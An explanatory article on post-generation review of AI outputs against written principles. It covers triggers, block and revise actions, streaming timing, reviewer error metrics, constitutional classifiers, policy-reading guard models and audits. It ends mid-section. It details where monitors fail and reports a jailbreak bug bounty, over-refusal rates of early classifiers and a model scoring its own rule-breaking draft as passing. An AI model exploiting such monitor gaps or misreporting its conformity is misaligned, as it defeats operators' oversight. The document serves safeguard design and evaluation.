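# Reviewing AI Outputs Against Written Principles: Triggers, Decision Logs and What an Audit Can Show

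## What it means to review a model's output against written principles

Post-generation review checks text that an AI model has already written against a set of written principles. A second program, or the same model under new instructions, does the checking, and the result determines whether the user receives the text, an altered version or nothing. Researchers often call the principles a constitution, while companies more often call them a policy and sell the checking software as a guardrail. *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, a 2025 survey by Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, describes guardrails as an external safety layer that can block, modify or flag an output, and that an operator can update without retraining the model.

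Such a check is needed because a language model's output depends partly on chance. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) represents an output as G(u, r), where u is the prompt and r is the random choices made during generation. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs, and a model that answered a question acceptably yesterday may answer it badly today. Testing the model beforehand gives information about the possible outputs, but it takes a review to judge the one about to be sent.

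### One reply, followed through a review

Suppose that a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on its website. (The example is invented, and its quantities have no medical meaning.) The chain has written a constitution of five principles:

1. State a dose only as the leaflet of the named product states it.
2. If the right dose depends on something the customer has not said, such as a child's weight or the strength of the product, ask before giving a number.
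3. Leave diagnosis and individual medical judgement to a pharmacist or doctor, and tell the customer how to reach one.
4. If the message suggests an overdose or another emergency, give the emergency number before anything else.
5. Disclose nothing about any customer's prescriptions or purchases.

Principles 2 and 3 closely resemble principles in published research. One example constitution in *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model to ask clarifying questions when context is missing and to stay within the limits of an assistant that is not a medical expert.

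A parent writes that her four-year-old daughter has a fever and asks how much of the chain's children's syrup she can give her. The assistant drafts: "You can give her 10 ml every four hours. Offer her plenty to drink."

Before the draft can go to the parent, the chain's software applies a trigger, the signal used to decide whether an output needs review. In this system the trigger is a simple rule that sends every draft containing a number followed by "ml", "mg" or "tablets" to the reviewer. A draft about opening hours skips review. If 200 of 1,000 drafts contain such a number, the escalation rate is 20%.

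The reviewer is whatever judges the draft against the constitution. It may be a classifier, which is a model trained to output a label, or a general language model. It receives the five principles, the parent's question and the draft, and it returns a verdict, in this case "revise". It also returns a rationale, which is that the draft violates Principle 2 by giving a number when the parent has stated neither the child's weight nor the strength of the syrup.

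The software acts on the verdict by sending the draft back to the assistant with the rationale. In the new draft, the assistant asks for the weight and the strength and gives the phone number of the pharmacist on duty. This draft contains no dose, but the software still reviews it because a rewrite can break a principle that the original followed. This time the verdict is "pass", and the parent sees the reply. The software also writes a decision record for each of the two reviews, listing what it reviewed, the constitution and reviewer it used, and the verdict.

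Much of this sequence exists in working systems. *PLLuM* (2025), the report on a family of Polish language models, describes a component named Guard that checks every request and reply passing between the user and the model. When a complete reply fails a check, Guard can send the model an internal repair prompt and check the revised answer before returning it. The operator can instead choose to return a fixed text.

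The reviewer also doesn't have to be a model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to draft hazard analyses for engineers, then runs eight deterministic checks on the finished document. One check treats vague words such as "adequate" or "timely" as errors. Another compares the technical standards the model cites with a reference list to catch invented ones. Such checks give the same answer every time, which a language model may not, but they work only for principles that a programmer can turn into code. Principle 2 of the pharmacy's constitution would be hard to code because the relevant facts differ from product to product.

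### Training, input filters and system prompts

Written principles can also be used earlier, to train the system. A method of this kind popularised the word "constitution". In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, 42,496 of them written by people and the rest by a model. After each answer, they asked the model to criticise its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrite it to address the criticism. They did this four times for each prompt and trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers under a randomly drawn principle, and its preferences supplied the reward for further training.

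Critique and revision at run time descend from this procedure, which uses the constitution to change the model's parameters, not to review live replies. When the trained model later answers a parent, nothing in the method compares that answer with the principles, so there is no verdict to log. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues call the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 an alignment tool rather than a binding statement, and remark that values documents "don't magically self-execute". They are writing about institutions, particularly who interprets the document when a military customer disputes it, but the remark applies equally well to software.

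In their 2022 experiments, Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions that followed were generally less harmful than the original answers. A reviewer can therefore improve a text while giving poor reasons for the change.

An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, points out in its product documentation that if the filter blocks the message, the operator does not pay for a call to the model. But Writer also warns that a model can produce personal data or a policy violation in response to clean input. In the pharmacy case, for example, there is nothing wrong with the parent's question, and a filter that stopped it would stop many reasonable customers. An output check also covers hostile input that the filter has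 missed. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, treats the output check as the final enforcement point, able to block a violating response even after an attack has influenced the agent.

The remaining candidate is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. The pharmacy could put its five principles there without reviewing the replies. Bell and colleagues compared prompting alone with a method in which a model drafts with the constitution in its prompt, then separately rates the draft on each principle from 1 to 5 and rewrites it if a rating is too low. They report that the later steps consistently improved conformity. Their explanation is that models trained to follow instructions are better at noticing a violation in a finished text than at avoiding it while writing. The separate rating also helps an auditor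 because it is a decision that the operator can store, whereas an instruction in a prompt leaves no record of whether the model followed it in a particular reply.

### Four actions and three timings

A verdict can lead to four actions. "Pass" sends the draft on unchanged. "Block" withholds it, usually replacing it with a refusal message, and leaves the parent without an answer. "Revise" changes it, either by having the model rewrite it or by making a narrower edit such as masking a name. "Escalate" hands the case to a person, in this example the pharmacist on duty, which adds human judgement but makes the parent wait and takes up the pharmacist's time. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* combines these actions. It blocks the export of a document that contains errors unless an engineer enters a written override, which becomes part of the document's manifest.

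The timing of the review determines which of these actions remain available. It is safest to review the draft once it is complete but before it is delivered. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a documentation page for its guardrail software, makes this the default, so every check finishes before the user sees any of the reply. The drawback is that the parent has to wait for both the whole reply and the review.

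Most chat products display text as the model produces it, which engineers call streaming. Software can review streamed text by holding back each chunk until it passes, or by showing each chunk at once and checking it in parallel. Amazon Web Services offers both options, as described in its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The default mode holds chunks back, which adds some delay. The parallel mode adds none, but users may see inappropriate text before the scan finishes, and the system can then block only what follows. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the interval in which a user may see such text the exposure window.

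This window matters a good deal for the pharmacy. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters. The sentence "You can give her 10 ml every four hours." has 40, so it fits inside the first chunk, and a parent whose screen shows chunks immediately could read the dose before the check returns a verdict.

How much text to review at a time is a compromise. More frequent checks can catch problems earlier, but they require more calls to the reviewer and judge less complete text. A reply of 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) in six sentences needs 120 calls if every token is checked, six if every sentence is checked, and one if the check comes at the end. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking after every sentence. Its system checks each sentence while the model writes the next, so the user notices little delay after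 the first, and it shows only sentences that have passed. Across five test datasets, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Results varied considerably between datasets, and on one the share wrongly flagged was 15.2%.

Another approach is to flag a reply before the violation appears. Kavumba and colleagues trained a model to estimate, from the text so far, how harmful the likely continuations are. On 813 unsafe replies, the largest version raised the alarm on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. An alarm counted as on time if it came no later than the end of the first sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe. In a system that shows text immediately, the parent could therefore read the dose before an on-time alarm.

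A review after delivery does not delay the reply, but it cannot stop a bad one from reaching the user. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes checks on completed outputs as well suited to batch work and retrospective auditing. In the pharmacy case, a nightly review could lead to a corrected message or a call from a pharmacist, if the chain has the parent's contact details.

| When the review happens | Delay for the user | What the user may see before the verdict | What the operator can still do |
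|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | The whole draft plus the review | Nothing | Pass, block, revise, escalate |
| During streaming, chunks held back | The first chunk plus its review, then usually little | Earlier chunks that passed | Stop the rest, escalate |
| During streaming, checks in parallel | None | Everything shown so far | Stop the rest, escalate |
| After delivery | None | The whole reply | Send a correction, escalate |

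The middle rows no longer include "revise" because this matches how current products behave. Guard, the Polish system, turns off automatic correction when it streams a reply, since the user may already have the earlier sentences. At the first violation, it stops the reply and sends a refusal. AWS likewise does not support masking sensitive information in its parallel mode.

### How to count a reviewer's errors

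Suppose the pharmacy's reviewer examines 1,000 drafts, and pharmacists who read all of them find that 100 violate the constitution and 900 do not. The reviewer flags 90 of the violations and 90 of the acceptable drafts. Its recall, the share of violations it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable drafts it wrongly flags, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged drafts that are violations, is 90 out of 180, or 50%.

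Precision depends on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts were violations, the same reviewer would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the other 990, so its precision would fall to about 8%. Published precision figures likewise depend on the share of violations in the test set. The classifier for harmful content in *PLLuM* reached a precision of 0.913 and a recall of 0.936 on a test set in which half of the texts were unsafe. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 9%. If one text in a hundred were unsafe, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

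Many reviewers produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold at which the score becomes a flag. Yu and colleagues write the rule as d = 1 if p(unsafe | x, y) ≥ η, where x is the user's query, y the text so far and η the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer flags, both correct and mistaken. The pharmacy might move from 0.5 to 0.8 and find that its reviewer now catches 70 of the 100 violations and wrongly flags only 9 of the 900 acceptable drafts. Recall has dropped to 70% and the false-positive rate to 1%, while precision has risen to 89%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed dose error is compared with a needless refusal.

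*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* calls a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A guard that blocks everything is sound and has a recall of 100%, while one that passes everything is permissive and has a false-positive rate of zero. An operator who reports only one of these rates therefore reveals very little about how well the guard works.

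When there are several scores or checks, the rule for combining them matters as much as the threshold. Bell and colleagues use the lowest score, so one principle rated below 3 is enough to start a revision. If the draft with the dose scored 5, 1, 3, 5 and 5 on the pharmacy's principles, its average would be 3.8, and a rule based on the average would let it through. Repeated checks during streaming can instead cause too many false alarms. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, six checks would wrongly stop about 6% of acceptable replies. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) therefore lets the operator set a number k and stops a reply only after k tokens have been judged harmful. A larger k causes fewer false alarms but more missed violations.

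### What an audit can ask

Someone who inspects the pharmacy's records may want to know whether the system recorded a decision, whether it followed its own procedure, or whether the decision was right. People easily confuse these questions, but each needs different evidence.

To find out whether the system recorded a decision, the auditor checks the log for an entry on the reply the parent received. The log can't show which entries are missing, so the auditor also needs a list of delivered replies from another source.

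The question of procedure is whether the chain followed its own rules. An auditor checks whether the draft with the dose went to the reviewer, as the trigger requires, whether the reviewer used the constitution in force that day, and whether the software checked the rewritten reply before sending it. A sufficiently detailed record can settle only questions like these, and answering them takes no medical knowledge. The engineer's written override in the hazard-analysis tool satisfies the procedure whether or not the engineer had good grounds for it.

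To judge whether the decision was right, someone competent, here a pharmacist, has to read the question and the reply. Nguyen and colleagues expect readable rationales to help auditors verify that enforcement matches the policy's intent, which assumes that the rationale states what actually produced the verdict. The auditor also has to say whether "right" means following the constitution or following good pharmacy practice, because a reply that repeats an out-of-date leaflet obeys Principle 1 and may still harm the child.

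A yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. The reviewer might have passed the original draft, with the correct constitution and a complete log entry, and the parent would have received a dose that ignored her daughter's weight. On another day, a software fault might cause the system to skip the review and leave no record, but still deliver a reply that no pharmacist would object to.

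## How blocking reviewers are built and how often their verdicts match human labels

Developers usually measure a reviewer's accuracy by running it on examples that people have already labelled and counting how often its verdicts match the labels. Reviewers come in two main designs. In one, the developer trains a classifier on examples that illustrate the constitution but never gives it the rules themselves. In the other, a language model receives the text of the constitution together with each output it judges. The designs differ in cost, in how quickly an operator can change the rules, and in what an auditor can inspect.

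### A classifier trained from a constitution

The best-known trained reviewer comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop people from using the company's Claude models to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

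The team began with a constitution in two parts. The harmful part lists forbidden categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless part lists related subjects the system should allow, such as naming common medications or explaining school chemistry. The team considers the harmless part essential for limiting refusals of legitimate questions.

A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote questions across these categories, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model filtered out any refusals. The team varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, added machine-written attempts to get past the safeguards, and mixed in harmless material. If the pharmacy did the same for Principle 2, it would produce thousands of invented questions about doses. Some replies would give a number too early, and others would ask for the child's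 weight first.

From this data the team trained two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the model's reply. The reply classifier works on streamed text. After every token, it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the software stops the reply once an estimate exceeds the threshold. The training loss is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_k)), summed over k = 1 … T

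T is the length of the reply in tokens, y is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p is the classifier's estimate after the first k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, which the team kept, with weight λ, to stabilise training. Because the penalty applies at every position, recognising a harmful reply early lowers the total. But a single high estimate is enough to stop a reply, so the team gradually shifted the penalty from each separate estimate to the highest estimate so far.

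Anthropic tested a first version through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). It offered them up to $15,000 per report for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Nine contained more than six answers at that level, and none contained more than five in full detail.

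However, this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so part of its resistance may come from blocking so much. The team calls that refusal rate impractical.

For a second version, the team expanded the harmless half of the constitution, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the guarded system refused over 95% of attacks of kinds left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. Unlike the system in the bounty, this version covered only chemical weapons, and no paid attackers tested it. When the team applied the improved method to the original, broader constitution, the resulting system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

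Both versions belong to a first generation that Anthropic superseded in 2026 with a system that combines a probe of the model's internal activity with a cascade of classifiers. Outside Anthropic, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same method to a publicly downloadable reviewer that checks only users' prompts. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, so that the classifier could not rely on alarming words. They report that across seven test sets their smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

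### A model that reads the policy at run time

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the other design, which grew out of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. This tool is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained the model on policy-labelling tasks, using reinforcement learning to reward it when its judgement matched that of human experts. OpenAI wanted the model to learn how to apply a policy, including one it had not seen before.

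The public models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, use the same approach. The operator puts the policy in the system message and the text to be judged in the user message, and the model returns its reasoning and its label separately. The operator can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Higher effort makes the analysis more thorough but slower.

The policy has to be written with some care. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts, which for the pharmacy's second principle might look like this:

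- **Instruction.** Decide whether the reply breaks Rule 2. Return 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, with the rule number and a reason of one or two sentences.
- **Definitions.** A "dose" is an amount or a frequency. A "deciding fact" is the patient's age or weight, or the strength of the product, if the leaflet makes the dose depend on it.
- **Criteria.** The reply breaks the rule if it gives a dose while a deciding fact is missing. It does not break the rule if it asks for that fact.
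- **Examples.** With no weight stated, "Give her 10 ml" is 1 and "How much does she weigh?" is 0.

A full policy would have four to six examples close to the boundary between allowed and prohibited content. One of OpenAI's policies for services with teenage users allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but treats it as a violation if the user adds that they want to try a dangerous internet challenge. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) announced a set of such policies, so operators no longer have to write every policy from scratch.

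The guide also advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule wins when two conflict. Early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens is the best length for a policy, though the model can produce reasonable output with about 10,000. This limits the use of a large constitution, since the 46 policies of *HaloGuard 1.0* would total 18,400 tokens at 400 tokens each. Some other guard models have even less room. *RePolicy* (2026) lists Granite Guardian 4.1-8B with a maximum context of 8,192 tokens.

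### What OpenAI's scores mean

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, an internal test, the model receives several policies at once. The second uses a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, and the third uses ToxicChat, a public set of messages that users sent to a chatbot.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
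|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before safeguard training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before safeguard training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are much lower than the others because an item counts as correct only if the model's label matches the reference label under every policy in the prompt. If a reviewer is right 95% of the time on each rule and its errors are independent, it would label all five of the pharmacy's principles correctly for 77% of drafts (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). With 15 rules, the figure would be 46%, about the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score. OpenAI does not say how many policies are in its test, so its scores can't be converted into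 an accuracy per policy.

The importance of a low exact-match score depends on how the operator uses the labels. If the reviewer blocks the pharmacy's draft for breaking Principle 3 when it actually breaks Principle 2, the block still protects the parent from the wrong dose. But the decision record will list the wrong principle, and anyone who counts violations by principle will get the wrong totals.

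The other two columns show F1, which combines precision and recall. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of violations caught, FP the number of acceptable texts wrongly flagged and FN the number of violations missed. Reviewers that make different kinds of errors can have the same F1. For example, if 100 of 1,000 pharmacy drafts contain violations, a reviewer that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 41 acceptable drafts has an F1 of 0.80. So does a reviewer that catches 70 and wrongly flags only 4, although it misses six times as many violations. Like precision, F1 falls when violations are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts contained violations, the first reviewer's F1 would be about 0.29 at the same error rates.

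Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured wrong flags and misses separately on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini had nearly the same accuracy, 83% and 85%. But Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones.

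An operator can use such figures to choose a reviewer if it can estimate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu calculates the average loss per item as (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss, where π is the share of items that are harmful, FA the false-positive rate, Miss the share of harmful items missed, and λ the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At Hu's error rates, if 1% of items are harmful, the average loss is 0.15 for OLMo and 0.19 for Qwen2.5-32B, even though Qwen is much more accurate. If 5% are harmful, the loss is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen. A pharmacy that did not know how often its assistant broke the rules could easily choose the wrong reviewer.

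### Independent tests in 2026

OpenAI chose the policies and supplied the reference labels for its internal test. In *SafePyramid*, a more demanding test, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne wrote 1,000 conversations and gave each one three policies of increasing difficulty. In the first policy, the reviewer can judge every rule separately. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can change the result of another. The third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts defined only in the policy. The score is the share of conversations for which the reviewer names every violated rule and no others.

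| Reviewer and method | Separate rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The 38.6% in the first column is less alarming than it looks, because these policies average 16 rules and a reviewer with independent errors would match that share of conversations exactly if it were right on only about 94% of rules. The fall to 2.0% in the second column is more worrying, because real policies are full of exceptions. For example, the pharmacy's Principle 4 puts the emergency number before anything else, which changes how the other principles apply.

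Most of that fall disappears when the model judges one rule at a time. The user guide gives a milder warning that each additional policy in a prompt slightly reduces accuracy. But the policies with exceptions have 29 rules on average, so judging each rule separately would take about 29 calls to the model per review. An operator would also have to arrange the relevant parts of the policy around each rule, which the researchers had done in advance.

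Zhang and colleagues also examined the causes of the errors. When the rules were separate, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. When the rules had exceptions, models tended to apply an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, even when the rest of the conversation ruled it out. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 considerably on the two harder levels but very little on the first.

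Other models that accept custom policies did worse. Even when judging one rule at a time at the easiest level, FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B matched the labels exactly in 26.7% of conversations and DynaGuard-8B in 6.5%. A model's ability to accept a policy is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will apply that policy.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this more directly by showing a reviewer the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts. A reviewer that relies on a general idea of unsafe content instead of the policy will get one of the two wrong. The same reviewer could score well on an ordinary test set, where the labels mostly agree with that general idea.

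### Choosing between the designs

A policy reader's main advantage is that its rules can be changed quickly. The pharmacy could edit Principle 2 and apply the new version immediately. With a trained classifier, it would have to generate new examples, retrain the model and reset the threshold. Training alone took 8 hours for the smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model and 31 for the larger, on two high-end graphics processors.

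Still, even a quick edit to a prompt requires retesting, since small changes can alter the results. Hu tried two changes on four general models and three test sets. When Hu reworded the instruction, the model's tendency to over-flag or under-flag stayed the same in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the tendency reversed in 4 of the 12.

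Trained classifiers are usually faster and use less compute. *RealGuard* (2026) compares its own guard, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning first, with GuardReasoner, which does write it out. At 8 billion parameters, RealGuard's guard took 57 milliseconds to give a verdict and GuardReasoner took 792. The faster guard also had a slightly higher F1 on user requests, 82.8 against 81.0. OpenAI reports that in some recent launches it used as much as 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning, although in subjects such as biology it uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines.

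OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to do the same job. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no special training in applying policies, so a model like gpt-oss-safeguard might have come closer. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its larger model achieved an F1 of 87.4 on the 2022 moderation set and 84.5 on ToxicChat, above every figure in OpenAI's table. However, its developers measured these scores themselves and used a different constitution, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

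The trade-off may be getting smaller. *Jev-Guard* (October 2026) checks the actions of AI agents against a tree of policies that the operator can edit. It was right on 93.7% of 7,033 records. A model that generates its verdict as text was right on 93.4%, and its median response time was almost nine times as long. The two systems had different prompts and training, so the design may not be the only reason for the difference in speed.

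For an auditor, the larger difference is in what the reviewer records. A trained classifier gives a score. If the log shows 0.83 for the pharmacy's draft, a pharmacist can see that the score exceeded the threshold but not which sentence or principle caused it. The score also may not be a reliable probability. Hu found that all six general models were overconfident, and that four dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average but still imperfect. Rescaling the general models' scores with a single number fitted to labelled data reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdict. Some trained classifiers provide more than a score. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* also outputs the most likely category of violation.

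A policy reader can cite the rule and explain how it applies. If the log shows that the draft was blocked under Principle 2 because the parent did not state a weight, the pharmacist can check that against the conversation in a few seconds. The explanation may still be wrong, and OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can include policy language that OpenAI never wrote. With a trained classifier, the auditor can read the constitution and sample the training examples, but these only show the behaviour the developer intended and don't explain a particular verdict.

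### What labelled test sets miss

Labelled test sets are most useful for comparison. If two reviewers judge the same items, their scores can't differ because one had easier items. An operator can also run the same set before and after a policy edit to see which verdicts changed. Predicting how a reviewer will perform in use from its test score is much harder.

A blocking reviewer will meet cases unlike those it was tested on. ShieldGemma, one of the dedicated guards that Hu tested, has a policy covering only four types of harm. It missed 50.2% of harmful items overall, and most of the harmful items in a dataset with a much wider range of harms. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. *Jev-Guard* reached 91.8% accuracy over 79,987 records from many tests. In one test of detecting vulnerable code, it was right on 96.9% of single functions but on only 50% of pairs of functions.

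A test may also measure performance on a slightly different task. ToxicChat contains users' messages, so a good score on it is only indirect evidence about judging replies. If a user asks a harmful question and the model politely refuses, an input filter should flag the question, but an output reviewer should accept the reply. One scoring rule in *CourtGuard* (2026) makes this distinction by treating a harmful prompt as unsafe when the response indicates compliance.

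The labels are open to dispute. *HaloGuard 1.0* examines 1,420 of its model's apparent errors and concludes that most of the harmful prompts the model seemed to have missed were mislabelled. That may be true of many of them, but the check used the developers' own constitution as the standard and covered only cases where the model disagreed with the labels. It could not find mistakes that the model and the test set shared, so the correction was likely to favour the model.

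*SafePyramid* has a different weakness, since its labels come from majority votes among language models. Domain experts checked a random sample, agreed with more than 90% of it and removed the cases they disputed. Some errors must remain in the part they did not check, and exact-match scoring magnifies them. If 1% of the rule labels were wrong, a perfect reviewer would match the labels on about 85% of the conversations with 16 rules. Removing ambiguous cases also makes the test cleaner than real use, where a reviewer has to decide those cases too.

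A fixed test set also doesn't show how the reviewer handles people who change a blocked request and try again. Anthropic's bounty partly fills this gap, because participants could study the system's reactions and resubmit a report after feedback. But payment required only half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

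The bounty also exposed a fault that no labelled test of the classifier could have found. In one report, the safeguards at first seemed to have failed completely. The team found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but the surrounding software still delivered up to 128 more tokens.

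## Experiments in which the reviewer rewrites the draft

A reviewer that rewrites the pharmacy's draft, instead of blocking it, can still give the parent a useful reply. Rewriting is harder to test than blocking, because each rewritten reply is new and so has no label in a fixed test set. Researchers therefore generate replies with and without the review and compare them, usually by having another language model judge them.

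### Reflect, line by line

Reflect, which Bell and colleagues published in January 2026, needs no training and uses a single model to draft, score and rewrite responses. In the algorithm below, x is the user's message, C is the constitution, M is the model and τ is a threshold the operator chooses. Each call to M also includes instructions specific to that call.

1. y = M(C, x). The model drafts a reply with the constitution in its prompt.
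2. s = M(C, x, y). The model scores the draft on every principle, from 1 (strongly disagree that it conforms) to 5 (strongly agree).
3. If the lowest score is at least τ, the software sends y and stops.
4. Otherwise, y′ = M(C, x, y, s). The model writes a critique of the draft and then a new reply.
5. The software sends y′.

Line 4 puts the critique before the new reply because Bell and colleagues want the critique to guide it. Whether the critique actually guides the reply is a question about its faithfulness.

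In the earlier example, the pharmacy's draft with the dose received invented scores of 5, 1, 3, 5 and 5. With τ = 3, the value used in all of the Reflect experiments, the 1 on Principle 2 starts a rewrite, but the 3 on Principle 3 alone would not. If the model had also given Principle 2 a 3, the parent would have received the dose.

A draft can clearly fail a principle and still score a 3. In one transcript that Bell and colleagues published, the small model Mistral-7B gave its own draft a 3 for asking clarifying questions, but wrote beside the score that the draft did not ask any. It did the same for a principle about local resources, and neither score was low enough to trigger a rewrite.

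Line 5 sends the new reply without scoring it. An operator can repeat lines 2 to 4, but the experiments used one round. In another transcript, a user asked how to take lecture notes, under a constitution that favoured local resources and references to American history. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave its draft a 2 for local resources and a 3 for history because the draft mentioned the Industrial Revolution. The rewritten answer recommended campus learning centres throughout, but it dropped the history and most of the explanation of how to take notes. A second round of scoring might have caught this.

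### Results on two unusual constitutions

Bell and colleagues drew 500 prompts at random from each of two public datasets of messages designed to provoke bad answers. One contains single questions and the other longer conversations. The team wrote a constitution for each dataset, using principles the models had not learned in training. The first has 12 principles, including gentle humour and attention to consequences seven generations ahead. The second has 10, including the one about American history. GPT-4.1 then scored every reply on every principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

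| Constitution | Model | Violations with the constitution in the prompt only | Violations after Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 12 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| 12 principles | Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 principles | Mistral-7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

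All six reductions are statistically significant. Each reply received one rating per principle, and the percentages are shares of these ratings, so they understate how many replies had a problem. With 12 principles, a rate of 7.7% means that GPT-4.1-mini violated 0.93 principles per reply on average. Reflect reduced this average to 0.41, and reduced Claude Haiku 3.5's from 5.7 to 1.6.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may benefit less. Within the GPT-4.1 family, Reflect raised the average score by 0.51 points for the smallest model and 0.07 for the largest.

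A revision can also follow a constitution more closely without being a better answer. When one user asked how to cause psychological harm through online harassment, the draft declined to explain but scored 1 for humour. The model therefore added a joke comparing a troll to a dinner guest who juggles knives, which counts as an improvement under that constitution.

To check the judge, the team asked 50 people recruited online to rate replies under the same principles. GPT-4.1 agreed with them on whether a reply violated a principle 89% of the time for one constitution and 81% for the other. People agreed with each other 85% and 80% of the time. This is encouraging, but raw agreement can be high by chance when violations are rare. Two raters who each flagged a random 10% of items would agree on 82% of them.

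### Rewriting replies that were already good

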